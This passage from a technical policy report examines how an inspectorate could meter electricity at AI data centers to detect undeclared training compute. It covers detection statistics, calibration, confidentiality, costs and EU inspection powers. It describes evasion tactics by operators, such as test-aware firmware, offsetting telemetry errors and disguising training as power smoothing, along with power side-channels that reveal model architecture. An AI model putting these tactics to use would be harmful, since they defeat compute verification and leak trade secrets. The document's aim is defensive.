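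| Requirement | Raw telemetry | Attested telemetry | Copy of the operator's signal | Inspectorate's own meter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | No | No | Box only | Yes |
| Design access | Little | Depends on the chip maker | Box only, unless the sensor's maker cooperates | Yes |
| Installation | No | No | Box only | Yes |
| Calibration | Possible with an outside meter | Possible with an outside meter | Possible, but the sensor stays with the operator | Yes |
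| Custody | No | Only with a tamper-indicating enclosure around the accelerator | Box only | Yes, with seals and visits |
| Signing keys | None | In the chip, certified by its maker | In the box | In the meter |
| Reading | Through the operator's software | On request | Direct, but limited to what the operator's instrument sends | Direct |

Raw telemetry meets almost none of the requirements, although unprotected data was once harder to falsify. At a German reprocessing plant that ran from 1971 to 1990, inspectors copied readings by hand from the operator's paper chart recorders for 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson note that the data had no authentication, but to falsify it the operator would have had to coordinate many recorders by hand, which software has since made unnecessary.

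Attested telemetry would make forgery much harder but leave the inspectorate dependent on the chip maker. A signal copied from a rack meter doesn't involve the chip maker, and the inspectorate controls everything from the box onward. The weak point of this approach is the sensor. The operator also sees the readings before making its declaration, so it can take advantage of the sensor's errors.

The inspectorate's own meter is the only one of the four that can meet all seven, and only if the inspectorate keeps up the visits. Buying a meter from a commercial supplier doesn't guarantee access to its design. Even with its own meter, an inspectorate doesn't get an independent measurement if it lets the operator's electricians fit the meter unobserved or accepts the operator's calibration certificate.

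Following the Rokkasho pattern, an inspectorate could combine two arrangements in one hall, putting its own meters on the dozen main panels and copying the operator's signals at the racks. Accelerator telemetry would add detail. The inspectorate would base its conclusion about total energy on the panel meters, so an operator who altered the rack sensors could change only how that total appeared to divide among the racks.

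### Evidence from pollution control

Pollution regulators have sometimes replaced a dependent measurement with a more independent one, and economists have measured how much the reported figures changed.

The strongest design is a randomized experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For about half the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accuracy. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59%. The reform made auditors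 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) studied China's switch to automatic air-quality monitors. Local officials had an interest in low readings, and automation made the data harder for them to alter. Cities switched on different days, so the researchers could compare reported pollution just before and just after each change. Reported concentrations of particles up to 10 micrometers across rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher.

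*Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO₂ Emissions Standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) covers a case closer to accelerator telemetry, because the monitors were in the plants' own smokestacks. After sulfur dioxide limits tightened in July 2014, the monitors recorded lower concentrations. Satellite measurements broadly supported the fall at plants under the looser limits but not at those under the strictest ones. This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because satellites also pick up pollution from other sources, but it suggests that automatic reporting alone may not ensure accurate readings when the operator controls the instrument.

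The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to AI data centers. The Gujarat reform changed auditors' selection, pay and supervision together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. In China, the switch changed both the instruments and the handling of the data, and the people with a motive to misreport were local officials, not companies.

In all three studies, the less independent source erred in favour of whoever controlled it. The Gujarat result also applies to contractors who install or calibrate an inspectorate's meters. If the operator chose and paid them, they would have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's old auditors, so it would be sensible to pay them from a common fund and recheck a sample of their work.

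In Gujarat, the falsified readings clustered just below the legal limit. An inspectorate could look for the same pattern in developers' declared training totals. But a cluster just under 10²⁶ operations would be ambiguous, because developers may lawfully plan a run to stay below the threshold, and there may be too few runs of that size to tell a pattern from chance.

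## Comparing the operator's record with the meter's

An inspectorate that has its own meters on a hall's main panels and also receives the operator's telemetry has two records of the same electricity. If the operator leaves chips out of its reports or makes their readings too low, the meter will record more energy than the reports explain. The inspectorate can look for such a gap by calculating

D = M − T − O

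where M is the energy its meter recorded over a period, T is the total energy the accelerators reported, and O is the energy that everything else behind the meter used, including processors, fans, switches, cooling and power-conversion losses. With perfect instruments and an honest operator, D would be zero.

M and T come straight from the two records, but someone has to estimate O. Operators already do this for their own purposes. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) describes a system that adjusts an AI cluster's power use to suit the electricity grid. Its developers read GPU power every second with nvidia-smi and compared it with rack meter readings taken every 20 seconds or every minute. They used both to build a model of rack power that allows for processors, network equipment and storage.

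Leaving a load or loss out of O can create a large false gap. On the US supercomputer Sierra, each block of 360 servers has its own wall meter. *Understanding Power and Energy Utilization in Large Scale Production Physics Simulation Codes* (2022) compared these meters' readings with the servers' own energy readings. Network switches accounted for about 15 watts per server, and power supplies and other losses added 15%. In a hall where chip telemetry totals 7 MW, leaving out a 15% loss would add about 1 MW to D.

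### How uncertain the difference is

Random errors in the power readings of 10,000 chips largely cancel when the readings are added up, but a shared bias does not. At 700 watts per chip, independent errors of 5% would put the total off by only about 3.5 kW, while a shared 5% bias would put it off by 350 kW. Real sensors probably fall in between. If the chips came in ten equal batches, each with an independent 5% bias, the total would be off by about 110 kW.

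When the errors in M, T and O are independent, their variances add:

σ(D)² = σ(M)² + σ(T)² + σ(O)²

Each σ is a standard deviation, and about 95% of errors fall within 2σ. The table applies this to a hall with 10,000 chips and 3 MW of other equipment, using average power instead of energy.

| Part of D | Average power | Assumed standard deviation | In kilowatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported chip power | 7 MW | 5%, shared by all chips | 350 |
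| Other equipment | 3 MW | 5% | 150 |
| Inspectorate's meter | 10 MW | 0.5% | 50 |

σ(D) = √(350² + 150² + 50²) ≈ 384 kW

If the inspectorate raises an alarm when D exceeds two standard deviations, or 768 kW, the operator would have to hide about 1,100 chips drawing 700 watts each to reach that level. Running at 35% of an H100's peak computing speed, those chips would take about ten months to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

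All of these inputs are assumptions, and nobody has published such a comparison for a real AI hall. The 10 MW total matches the rough figure in *How to Catch a GPU* for 10,000 H100-class chips, though it is lower than the 12.5 MW used earlier. The 5% for telemetry is about the error that tests found on single GPUs, and treating all of it as shared across GPUs is pessimistic. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* reports that testing during product development found the servers' power counters to be within 5% of the true value on one AMD-based supercomputer and within 1% on another. The 5% for other equipment is a guess.

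Hidden chips also need servers and cooling. If these add 300 watts per chip, as they do for the declared chips in this example, about 770 hidden chips would reach the alarm level.

The errors are sometimes correlated. Suppose the inspector doesn't measure the other equipment and assumes it uses 43% as much power as the chips report using, which is the ratio of 3 MW to 7 MW. A 5% telemetry error then affects both T and O, and the two errors add up to 500 kW. The alarm level rises to about 1,400 hidden chips, even if the 43% is exactly right. Separate meters on the cooling and network equipment would avoid this.

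### Calibrating the telemetry against a meter

The shared telemetry bias accounts for 83% of the variance in the example, so it makes sense to reduce it first. In a witnessed run, inspectors watch while the hall's chips run an agreed program, then compare the reported energy with a trusted measurement. If the chips report 6.65 MW when they really draw 7 MW, the inspectorate multiplies later reports by 1.053. If this correction is accurate to 1%, the telemetry's contribution falls from 350 kW to 70 kW, and

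σ(D) = √(70² + 150² + 50²) ≈ 173 kW.

A two-standard-deviation alarm then goes off at about 490 hidden chips, which would take about 22 months to reach the European threshold. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the other equipment. Measuring that equipment to 2% would lower the figure to about 300 chips, while replacing the 0.5% meter with a 0.2% one would lower it only to about 480.

The hall's meter alone can't provide a 1% calibration, because the 150 kW uncertainty about other equipment is 2% of the chips' power. One solution is to fit reference meters to a random sample of chips. If individual sensors differ randomly by 5%, a sample of 100 measures their average error to within about 0.5%. With reference meters accurate to 0.5%, the combined uncertainty is about 0.7%. But a reference meter has to be connected to the chip's power supply, which is difficult to reach in the modules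 used in most large training servers.

Another solution is to run the hall at low load and then at full load. The constant part of O drops out when the inspector compares the increase in the operator's record with the increase in the meter's. But fan power and conversion losses also rise with the load, so they do not drop out entirely. In Kocher and colleagues' server, the parts that no sensor covers drew 158 watts more under stress than at idle.

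In practice, calibration has reduced error by less than a drop from 5% to 1%. Kocher and colleagues tested Code Carbon, a program that estimates a computer's energy use from GPU and processor readings plus an assumption about memory. Its estimates were up to 10.3% below their laboratory meter's readings. Adding a correction for the uncovered parts, based on calibration runs, cut the maximum error to 8.9%, or 6.6% when they knew roughly how heavy the load would be. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* reports that the cluster's power supplies read too high. Of the several ways its engineers tried to summarize the readings, taking the 70th percentile of each minute's values came closest to the sensors on the power panels. This correction depends on how the load varies within a minute, so it might not carry over to a different kind of work.

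If hidden chips are already running during the witnessed calibration run, their power becomes part of the baseline, and later comparisons will look normal. Inspectors should count the chips on the day of the run. They should also repeat the calibration after a driver update, since an update can change how the chips report power.

An instrument can also read correctly only while someone is testing it. *Authentication of Nuclear Material Assays Made with In-Plant Instruments* (Hatcher, Hsue and Russo, 1982), a study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, examines how IAEA inspectors could rely on instruments that a nuclear plant's operator owns and runs. It describes a "button under the table" that makes an instrument read correctly for test samples and incorrectly for the plant's own material. Altered firmware could do the same to an accelerator, giving accurate readings during the witnessed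 run and readings that are too low afterwards.

Hatcher and colleagues consider concealing which items are tests but warn that an operator may find a covert way to identify them. In a data center, an inspector could start an agreed program at a random time on chips already doing other work, though the operator would see the program arrive.

The study also describes a technique called add-a-gram, in which an inspector measures an unknown sample, adds a known amount and measures again. An instrument that reads 10% low will show only 90% of the added amount, but one that always reads 10 grams low will show the full amount, so the test misses the second fault. An inspector could do the same by switching on a known 100 kW load in the hall. This would reveal a meter that reads a fixed percentage low, but not a cable that carries a constant load around the meter.

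### Where to set the alarm

With a combined standard deviation of 384 kW and an alarm at 768 kW, the inspectorate would catch 1,100 hidden chips only about half the time, because the errors in D are as likely to lower it as to raise it. The inspectorate could reliably catch only a larger number of hidden chips, and that number depends on how many false alarms it accepts.

| Alarm threshold | Chance of a false alarm at an honest hall | Hidden chips for a 95% chance of an alarm, 5% telemetry bias | The same, 1% telemetry bias |
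|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 standard deviations | 5% | 1,800 | 810 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2,000 | 900 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2,550 | 1,150 |

These figures assume normally distributed errors and count only values of D that are too high. Kimpson and colleagues also use a one-sided test, because hidden work can only add energy. In a comparison of two records, a strongly negative D deserves attention too, because it could mean that some of the declared chips draw power from a cable that bypasses the meter.

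If the errors were independent from month to month, a 2.3% false-alarm rate would give an honest hall about a 24% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. But most of the error here is a bias that stays the same. Among 100 honest halls, two or three would have a bias large enough to set off the alarm, and would do so nearly every month until someone calibrated their telemetry. For the same reason, averaging a year of comparisons hardly reduces the uncertainty.

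A constant bias cancels when the inspectorate compares D in two months with similar loads. If the remaining errors vary by 50 kW from month to month, the difference between two months varies by about 70 kW. An alarm set at twice that, about 140 kW, would respond to about 200 new hidden chips.

Nuclear inspectors face the same choice with a quantity called material unaccounted for (MUF). Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the documentation for a safeguards analysis program, defines it for each area of a plant and each period as

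MUF = inputs − outputs − increase in inventory.

A nuclear material balance is never exactly zero, even when nothing is missing, because every measurement has an error. Analysts combine the random and systematic errors of all the measurements into one standard deviation, and an alarm typically means that the balance exceeds two or three of these. The Joint Research Centre's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) explains that the values are used to judge balances against their uncertainties and to verify a state's declarations through independent measurements. Published target values for power sensors would help in the same way, because the operator and the inspectorate would otherwise have to argue about how much error to allow.

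A material balance relies on the operator's figures, so the IAEA remeasures a sample of items and compares its results with the operator's. It also uses D for the difference between these two sets of measurements. According to *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, inspectors subtract D from MUF to guard against falsified accounts that conceal a loss. When an operator has falsified the figures for some items, MUF − D varies more, because the sample may contain many of those items or none.

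More frequent checks don't necessarily help. Sandia National Laboratories summarize work by the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech on slow losses spread over several periods. When the inspector doesn't know the pattern of the loss and keeps the overall false-alarm rate fixed, the best test is a single balance covering all the periods. Splitting the plant into smaller areas doesn't improve detection either, though it helps locate a loss. Frequent balances can catch a sudden loss earlier.

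For the hall, this suggests checking a quarterly total for a steady hidden load and monthly figures for a sudden one. Comparing each of the roughly 313 racks separately at two standard deviations would produce about seven false alarms each time. But rack meter readings usually exclude the hall's cooling, which reduces the uncertainty in O.

The IAEA bases its planning on four numbers: the amount of material that matters, the time within which inspectors should detect its loss, the probability of detecting it and the probability of a false alarm. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* notes that the IAEA's advisers called the values they proposed in 1977 provisional guidelines, not requirements.

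The IAEA has trouble meeting its detection goals at large plants. Rokkasho's planned 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year would contain very roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium. A 1% uncertainty in the annual balance would be 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisits Miller's earlier argument that the IAEA could not meet these goals at large plutonium plants.

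Percentage errors cause the same difficulty in AI data centers. Under the same assumptions, a site with 100,000 chips could hide about 11,000 of them below the alarm level, and those chips would reach the European threshold in a month. As sites grow, the inspectorate would have to calibrate more accurately or rely more on other evidence.

### When the two records agree

A small D is evidence that the operator reported about as much chip energy as its chips used, but it gives little information about what the chips were doing. If an operator trains a model on chips it declares as serving users, and reports their power accurately, M, T and O are all correct and D is close to zero.

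Kimpson and colleagues showed on a single A100 that a cheating run can use the same total energy as an honest one. The honest run multiplied numbers that took a lot of energy to process. The cheating run did the same number of declared multiplications on numbers that took less energy, and used the energy it saved for hidden arithmetic in a different format. In the largest case, the declared work took up about 22% of the chip's capacity and the hidden work another 41%. An accurate tensor-activity counter would probably have shown the extra busy time, so an inspector who trusts the telemetry should look at more than energy.

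Honest operators also use power for computation that produces nothing useful. Engineers at the 100 MW cluster keep GPUs busy with dummy arithmetic when a training run pauses, because sudden drops in power could harm the grid or the site's equipment. The dummy arithmetic can draw nearly 800 watts per chip. An operator could label hidden training as power smoothing, and its energy record would still match the meter's.

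Two errors can also cancel. To hide 500 chips that draw 350 kW, an operator could report 735 watts instead of 700 for each declared chip. These readings would be only 5% too high, within the sensors' normal error. Errors can cancel by accident too. In the test by Kocher and colleagues, Code Carbon assumed 750 watts for memory that used 12. This partly offset the roughly 800 watts it left out for other parts of the server, so its total was much more accurate than its components.

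Agreement between the two records is also weak evidence of accuracy if both come from the same sensor. *Evaluating the Energy Measurements of the IBM POWER9 On-Chip Controller* (2023) found that two separate parts of a server reported the same total power. The researchers could not use this to judge accuracy, because both values might have come from the same sensors. An inspectorate that checked accelerator readings against the server's own management controller could have the same problem.

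### Innocent reasons for a gap

Hatcher and colleagues stress above all that a strange measurement is more likely to come from a failed instrument or an operator's mistake than from tampering. They cite an earlier paper by Hatcher and give no count of cases, so this is an expert judgement about nuclear plants around 1980. Even a count would leave the amount of tampering uncertain, because successful tampering produces no strange measurement. Still, the judgement seems reasonable for data centers, where thousands of sensors and logging programs can fail without tampering.

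| Cause | Effect on D | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Clocks out of step | Brief positive and negative values when the load changes | Shifting one record in time removes them |
| Missing telemetry | Too high | The number of readings is too low, while the energy counters still have the total |
| Failed chip sensor | Too high, by up to 700 watts per chip | The reading stays at zero or never changes |
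| Failed current transformer | Too low | One panel's reading suddenly falls by about a third |
| Unmodelled cooling | Higher in hot weather | D follows the outdoor temperature |
| Battery charging | High while charging, low while discharging | A separate meter on the battery shows the flow |

Clock errors matter mainly over short periods. Suppose the hall's load falls from 10 MW to 4 MW and the operator's clock is one minute behind the meter's. The two records then differ by 100 kWh. Over an hour, this averages 100 kW, the draw of about 140 chips, but over a month it is negligible.

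Missing data can matter more. If the operator's software adds up only the readings it has and 5% are missing, T is about 350 kW too low, the equivalent of 500 hidden chips. The gaps may also not be random. When Kocher and colleagues used nvidia-smi, the periods with few readings also had falsely low power values, so filling the gaps with the average of those readings would not have corrected the total.

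Cooling is hard to model because it varies with the season and each building's equipment. The engineers of the 100 MW cluster planned for 300 kW of cooling and other mechanical load on each main switchboard, but the actual load could exceed that for short periods in summer. If a third of the example's 3 MW is cooling, a 15% rise in a hot week adds 150 kW to D.

Hatcher and colleagues recommend that operators run a measurement-control program, which uses routine tests to catch ordinary faults before anyone considers tampering as a cause. Tests for simple faults should be more frequent than tests for complicated ones. In a data center, software could check every day that each chip has reported and that the clocks agree, and inspectors could compare the meters with a reference instrument at each visit.

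### From a data check to an inspection

Since most gaps probably have innocent causes, an inspectorate would waste a lot of effort sending a team to every one. But a slow inquiry gives a cheating operator time to remove the evidence. The 1,100 hidden chips in the example would fit in about 35 racks, which staff could probably unplug and move within days. A workable inquiry would therefore start with steps the operator can't observe.

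1. The inspectorate saves both records and checks its own data for gaps, clock errors, failed meters and changes in driver version. This should take hours, not weeks.
2. Analysts look for a pattern. A gap that follows chip power suggests a calibration error, while one that follows the weather suggests cooling. A constant gap that began on a particular day suggests new equipment, declared or not.
3. The inspectorate asks the operator for an explanation and for maintenance records, with a short deadline. To keep the operator from fitting its answer to the numbers, the inspectorate should ask before it reveals the size of the gap.
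4. Inspectors test the instruments on the suspect panels against a reference meter. They can also replace a suspect part with one from the inspectorate's own stock, which Hatcher and colleagues consider simpler and more effective in some cases than inspecting the original.
5. Inspectors repeat the witnessed run, add a known load, or do both.
6. If the gap remains, inspectors arrive without notice, count the accelerators, compare their serial numbers with the telemetry and trace the power cables.

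The IAEA follows a similar procedure. According to its safeguards glossary, routine inspections may check the possible causes of unaccounted-for material, and inspectors may verify that instruments work and are correctly calibrated. If the state's explanations and the results of routine inspections aren't adequate, the IAEA can consult the state immediately and then carry out a special inspection with wider access. Consulting the state gives it some warning, which is one reason to do as much as possible through routine inspections.

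Two other IAEA practices would help with the last step. At some nuclear fuel plants, operators send their working data to an electronic mailbox in near real time, and inspectors come at short notice on random dates. A data center could similarly record which chips are in which racks, for inspectors to compare with what they find. The IAEA also inspects several plants at once, to stop them from lending each other material and having it counted twice. An operator with two halls could move hidden chips from one to the other, so inspectors should visit both on the same day.

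Some gaps will remain unexplained even after an inspection, particularly where staff have since replaced the equipment involved. The inspectorate could then recalibrate the telemetry and watch whether the gap returns. Meanwhile, it could have the operator rerun samples of its declared work from the affected period, which would also test the operator's account of what the chips were doing.

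## Confidentiality, cost and rights of access

An inspectorate can follow up an unexplained gap much more easily if it already has meters in the building, but the operator has reasons to refuse them. The best is that a probe that samples fast enough to reveal training may also reveal trade secrets.

### What a power cable gives away

Maia, Xiao and colleagues, in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2022), used a $3 sensor to measure the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. From a single query, they could work out the types of layer in a neural network, their widths and the order in which they ran. They had to know the size of the input and how many inputs the chip processed at once, but not what the inputs were.

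Xiao, Feng and colleagues, in *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2026), recovered complete model architectures without touching the cable, from up to 6 meters away and through walls. On five high-end consumer GPUs, they divided the signal into layers with 97.6% accuracy and estimated the layers' settings with 94.0% accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp, whose probe distinguished training from inference, cite other attacks that recovered a model's weights, and some that reconstructed users' text from which parts of a model processed each token.

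Installing a meter could add to an operator's confidentiality risk, even though the chips emit these signals anyway. A data center is a harder target than a single card, because a 6-meter circle in a full hall would take in hundreds of accelerators with overlapping signals. A clamp around one chip's cable largely removes that difficulty, which makes it useful to an inspector but worrying for an operator. It would also record for months, and the stored recordings would be a target for theft.

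Ordinary telemetry is far coarser. Suppose a 40-layer model runs on one chip and produces a token every 20 milliseconds, so each layer takes half a millisecond. The data volumes below assume 2 bytes per probe sample and nine 4-byte counters for the telemetry.

| Source | Readings per second | Detail | Data per chip per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast probe | 10 million | 5,000 readings per layer | 1.7 terabytes |
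| Slower probe | 38,000 | 19 readings per layer | 6.6 gigabytes |
| Telemetry | 1 | One reading per 2,000 layers | 3 megabytes |

Gargiulo and Kulp call telemetry privacy-preserving, which seems right for a model's architecture. But a year of one-second counters would still show when each large run began and ended, how much memory it used and how often it crashed. A competitor could use that to guess when the next model will appear. Operators already resist much smaller disclosures. In TechTarget's *Regulation watch*, an interview about data-center reporting rules, Subodha Kumar of Temple University says companies don't want to disclose how they operate, and he names balancing transparency with intellectual property as one of their biggest challenges.

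### Sampling more slowly

An inspectorate could offer to record less detail by sampling less often. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier was right 96.6% of the time at about 10 million samples a second and 94.6% of the time at about 38,000. But it was right only 92.1% of the time at 76,000 samples a second, so a difference of a point or two may be chance. If the 2-point loss is real, it adds about 200 mistakes for every 10,000 chips checked.

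Those figures come only from undisguised work. The extra rule that caught the hardest disguise looks for a short dip in the current, and it has to distinguish a parameter update from an idle chip. It does so by checking how much of the signal lies below 10 kilohertz, because an idle chip produces mostly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kilohertz. At 38,000 samples a second, the slower probe can't record anything above 19 kilohertz, so the rule would lose most of that contrast. It might still work with a new threshold, but the slower probe's 95% isn't evidence that it would.

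Slower sampling may also protect less than it appears to. Gargiulo and Kulp measured how well the slower signal identifies the type of work, not how much of the model it exposes. With 19 readings per layer, the boundaries between layers could well remain visible. A much lower rate would be safer for the operator and might be enough for the inspectorate, since the phases of training in their recordings differed most clearly below 200 cycles a second. At 500 samples a second, each reading in the example would cover four layers. Nobody appears to have tested a classifier on this kind of signal at that rate.

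Whatever sampling rate the parties choose, the operator needs assurance that the inspectorate can't raise it later. A software setting is poor assurance. An analog filter between the sensor and the digitizer would be better, because it removes the high-frequency part of the signal before the electronics can record it, and the operator's engineers can test it with a signal generator.

Moving the meter further from the chip has a similar effect. A meter on a main panel measures the combined power of hundreds of accelerators, which hides most details of any one program. The simulated hall meter could still detect the repeating power pattern of a large run with only two readings a second. Meters this far from the chip are the easiest kind to accept for an operator that objects mainly to leaking program details.

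### Letting only a verdict out

The sealed unit could also analyze the signal itself, delete the recording and send the inspectorate only "training" or "no training" for each five-second window. This would be 17,280 bits a day, or about 2 kilobytes, instead of 1.7 terabytes.

The small output protects the operator even if the inspectorate has built a dishonest device. If 10,000 such devices secretly used every verdict to carry stolen data, they would need about 127 years to send out a one-terabyte model. The limit protects a model's architecture much less than its weights, because a description of the layers might fit in 300 bytes, which one device could send in a little over three hours.

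The drawback is that the inspectorate can no longer check the device's work. If a unit reports "training" for six hours, nobody can examine the signal to see whether the chip was processing long documents instead. This mistake is likely, since one published classifier labelled every window of that kind of work in Kimpson's recordings as training. A device that wrongly reports "no training" for six months is worse, because nothing prompts anyone to investigate.

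Storing only verdicts also prevents the inspectorate from re-examining past activity. If it learned of a new disguise in June, it could add examples of it to the classifier's data and search stored recordings from January. Without the recordings, it could only update the device, and could detect the disguise only if the operator used it again.

Inspectors can recover part of what is lost by running known training jobs on the monitored chip and checking whether the device reports them. If it catches all of 60 independent tests, its miss rate on that kind of job is probably below 5%. The tests give little evidence about kinds of jobs the inspectors didn't think to try.

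Two compromises look more promising:

- The device could send out the 30 numbers that Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier uses for each recording, in place of the recording itself. The inspectorate could then apply an improved classifier to old data, though it couldn't look for a feature that the device had never calculated. Fourteen of these numbers describe how the signal divides among frequency bands, so they may reveal something about the model, though much less than the full trace.
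- The device could keep encrypted recordings on site, with one key held by the operator and another by the inspectorate, so that both have to agree before anyone opens a file. After an alarm, they would open only the minutes in question. At 38,000 samples a second, 90 days of recordings take up about 590 gigabytes per chip, which fits on one ordinary drive. At 10 million, they take up 155 terabytes.

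Under the second compromise, an operator with something to hide would refuse to use its key, so the agreement would have to treat a refusal as a violation or let an arbitrator release the file. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar but simpler arrangement, taken from IAEA practice, in which inspectors read the device's logs on site while the operator's staff supervise them.

### Firmware that both sides can inspect

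An operator may also fear that the box contains more than a meter, such as a radio, a microphone or a circuit that cuts the power on command. Baker and colleagues propose that the parties agree on one design that is as simple as possible, with open-source plans that every side has examined. The operator could watch the manufacturing, scan each device before installation and take a random sample apart. It could also keep the devices off the internet so that nobody can send them a message.

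Publishing the firmware helps only if the device runs what the parties published. Each side would need to build the firmware from source, get an identical file and compare its hash with the one in the device. The inspection also has to happen before the inspectorate seals the unit, since taking a sealed meter apart destroys the evidence the seal is meant to preserve. A common stock of spares would solve this. The operator picks some at random to dismantle, and the inspectorate installs the others.

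Openness makes detection harder, however. An operator that has the classifier's code and thresholds can test disguises on its own chip until one passes. Rahman and Tajdari found their most effective disguise by studying an earlier classifier in this way. An inspectorate could publish the firmware and keep the thresholds secret. The operator would then not know exactly what the device looks for, but it could still confirm that the device cannot send out more than the agreed number of bits. The verdicts would also have to be encrypted, for the same reason that the IAEA masks its trigger signals.

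### What metering costs at each point

Baker and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 for an H100, so the chips in a hall of 10,000 would cost about $300 million. The parts for metering would cost far less. Fitting every accelerator with the open-source meter described earlier would take up to €1 million in parts, and boxes to copy the signal from every rack feed would cost about $230,000. Neither price includes a tamper-indicating enclosure, installation or the inspectorate's staff, and a meter built to resist a state would surely cost more.

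The table compares the measurement points for that hall. The hours are based on an inspector spending ten minutes on each meter, as in the earlier estimate for rack meters.

| Measurement point | Devices | Interruption to install | If the device fails | Inspector hours for one full check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | A few | Possibly a planned outage, agreed with the utility | Reading lost; load unaffected if the sensor is a coil | About 1 |
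| Hall | About 12 | Possibly one panel at a time | The same | 2 |
| Rack | About 630 | Little, if one feed can carry the rack while a technician works on the other | The same | 105 |
| Server | At least 1,250 | Each server in turn | One server may stop | At least 208 |
| Chip | 10,000 | Every server opened, or new servers ordered | One accelerator or its server may stop | 1,667, plus the time to open servers |

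**Downtime.** If a technician needs two hours per server to fit meters at the chips, the hall loses 20,000 chip-hours. A $30,000 chip that lasts five years costs about 70 cents an hour, so the lost time costs about $14,000 at the chips' purchase price, though the lost rental income would be higher. The timing of the installation matters more, because removing one server may force a large training run to stop and restart from its last saved copy. Meters are cheapest to install during the hall's construction or between runs.

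**Liability.** A coil around an insulated cable can break without affecting the current inside, but precise readings for single chips may require a device inserted into the power supply, and its failure would affect the current. If each of 10,000 inserted devices failed once in a hundred years on average, the hall would have about 100 failures a year. Most would cost little, since an eight-chip server that waits two days for an inspector loses about $260 in depreciation. But if one failure held up a run on 37,000 chips for two days, the idle chips alone would cost about $1.2 million.

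The operator will want to know who pays if a faulty meter leaves a data hall idle. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement leaves claims between the IAEA and a state over damage from safeguards to international law, which would be a slow remedy for the company. An agreement on data centers could make the inspectorate liable for faults in its own equipment up to a fixed sum. It could also let the operator bypass a failed meter immediately, as long as a camera records the work, because operators are unlikely to accept a meter if they can't restore their own power.

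Checking every meter in one hall four times a year would take more than 6,600 hours if the meters were at the chips, or about four inspectors working full time, and 420 hours if they were at the racks. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff in July. If all 36 spent 1,600 hours a year each only on checking rack meters, they could cover about 137 such halls, not counting time for travel or investigating alarms.

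These figures are for one hall. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. At up to €100 per meter, the parts alone for a meter on each chip would have cost up to €150–200 million, and the meters would also have had to be made and installed.

### Who could install a meter today

No law examined here gives a regulator an express right to install a meter on an AI data center's power supply and leave it there. The European Union comes closest to having the other powers an inspectorate would need.

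*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how the European Commission may evaluate general-purpose AI models. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity.

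Engineers at a model provider can normally see GPU counters, so employee-level access to the hosting infrastructure could well include telemetry. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, though, and the machines that serve a model to users are often different from the ones that trained it. The article on access doesn't mention meters or any other installed device. Under its other powers, by contrast, the Commission can keep a model off the market in an urgent case.

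The regulation addresses some of the operator's worries. Outside experts who work for the Commission must keep business secrets confidential, and the Commission has to check their security arrangements before it appoints them. It also has to consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months, a safeguard that Gujarat's old audit system lacked. Providers' right to see the evidence against them would complicate the use of meter data. A provider facing a fine can see the documents that the Commission cites against it, except for the confidential parts, which its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see under a duty of secrecy. An inspectorate that relied on a classifier's alarm might have to explain to those lawyers and experts how the classifier works.

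Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission may also require model providers to supply documents and any further information needed to show that they comply, with fines for incorrect or misleading answers. Telemetry logs could fall under this if the Commission could show why it needed them. The Commission's AI Office sent the first such requests in late August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq. Mondaq reports that they concerned safety and security, copyright and summaries of training data. Operators would choose and send any logs themselves, so the Commission would receive raw telemetry, with fines to deter false reporting.

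The EU's AI Office also has a right of entry, but for a different purpose. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, a summary of the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, lists on-site inspections among the Office's new powers. *Article 75a*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, ties these powers to the Office's supervision under another article. Mondaq describes that supervision as covering AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model and AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. An inspector who wanted to check a training run would have to argue that the check was part of this supervision.

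*Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, as given on ai-act-law.eu, lets officials seal premises and records for the duration of an inspection, with help from the police if someone obstructs them. A meter's seal, however, is needed between inspections. The power also applies only within the EU, and two of the largest known sites, Colossus and Stargate Abilene, are in the United States.

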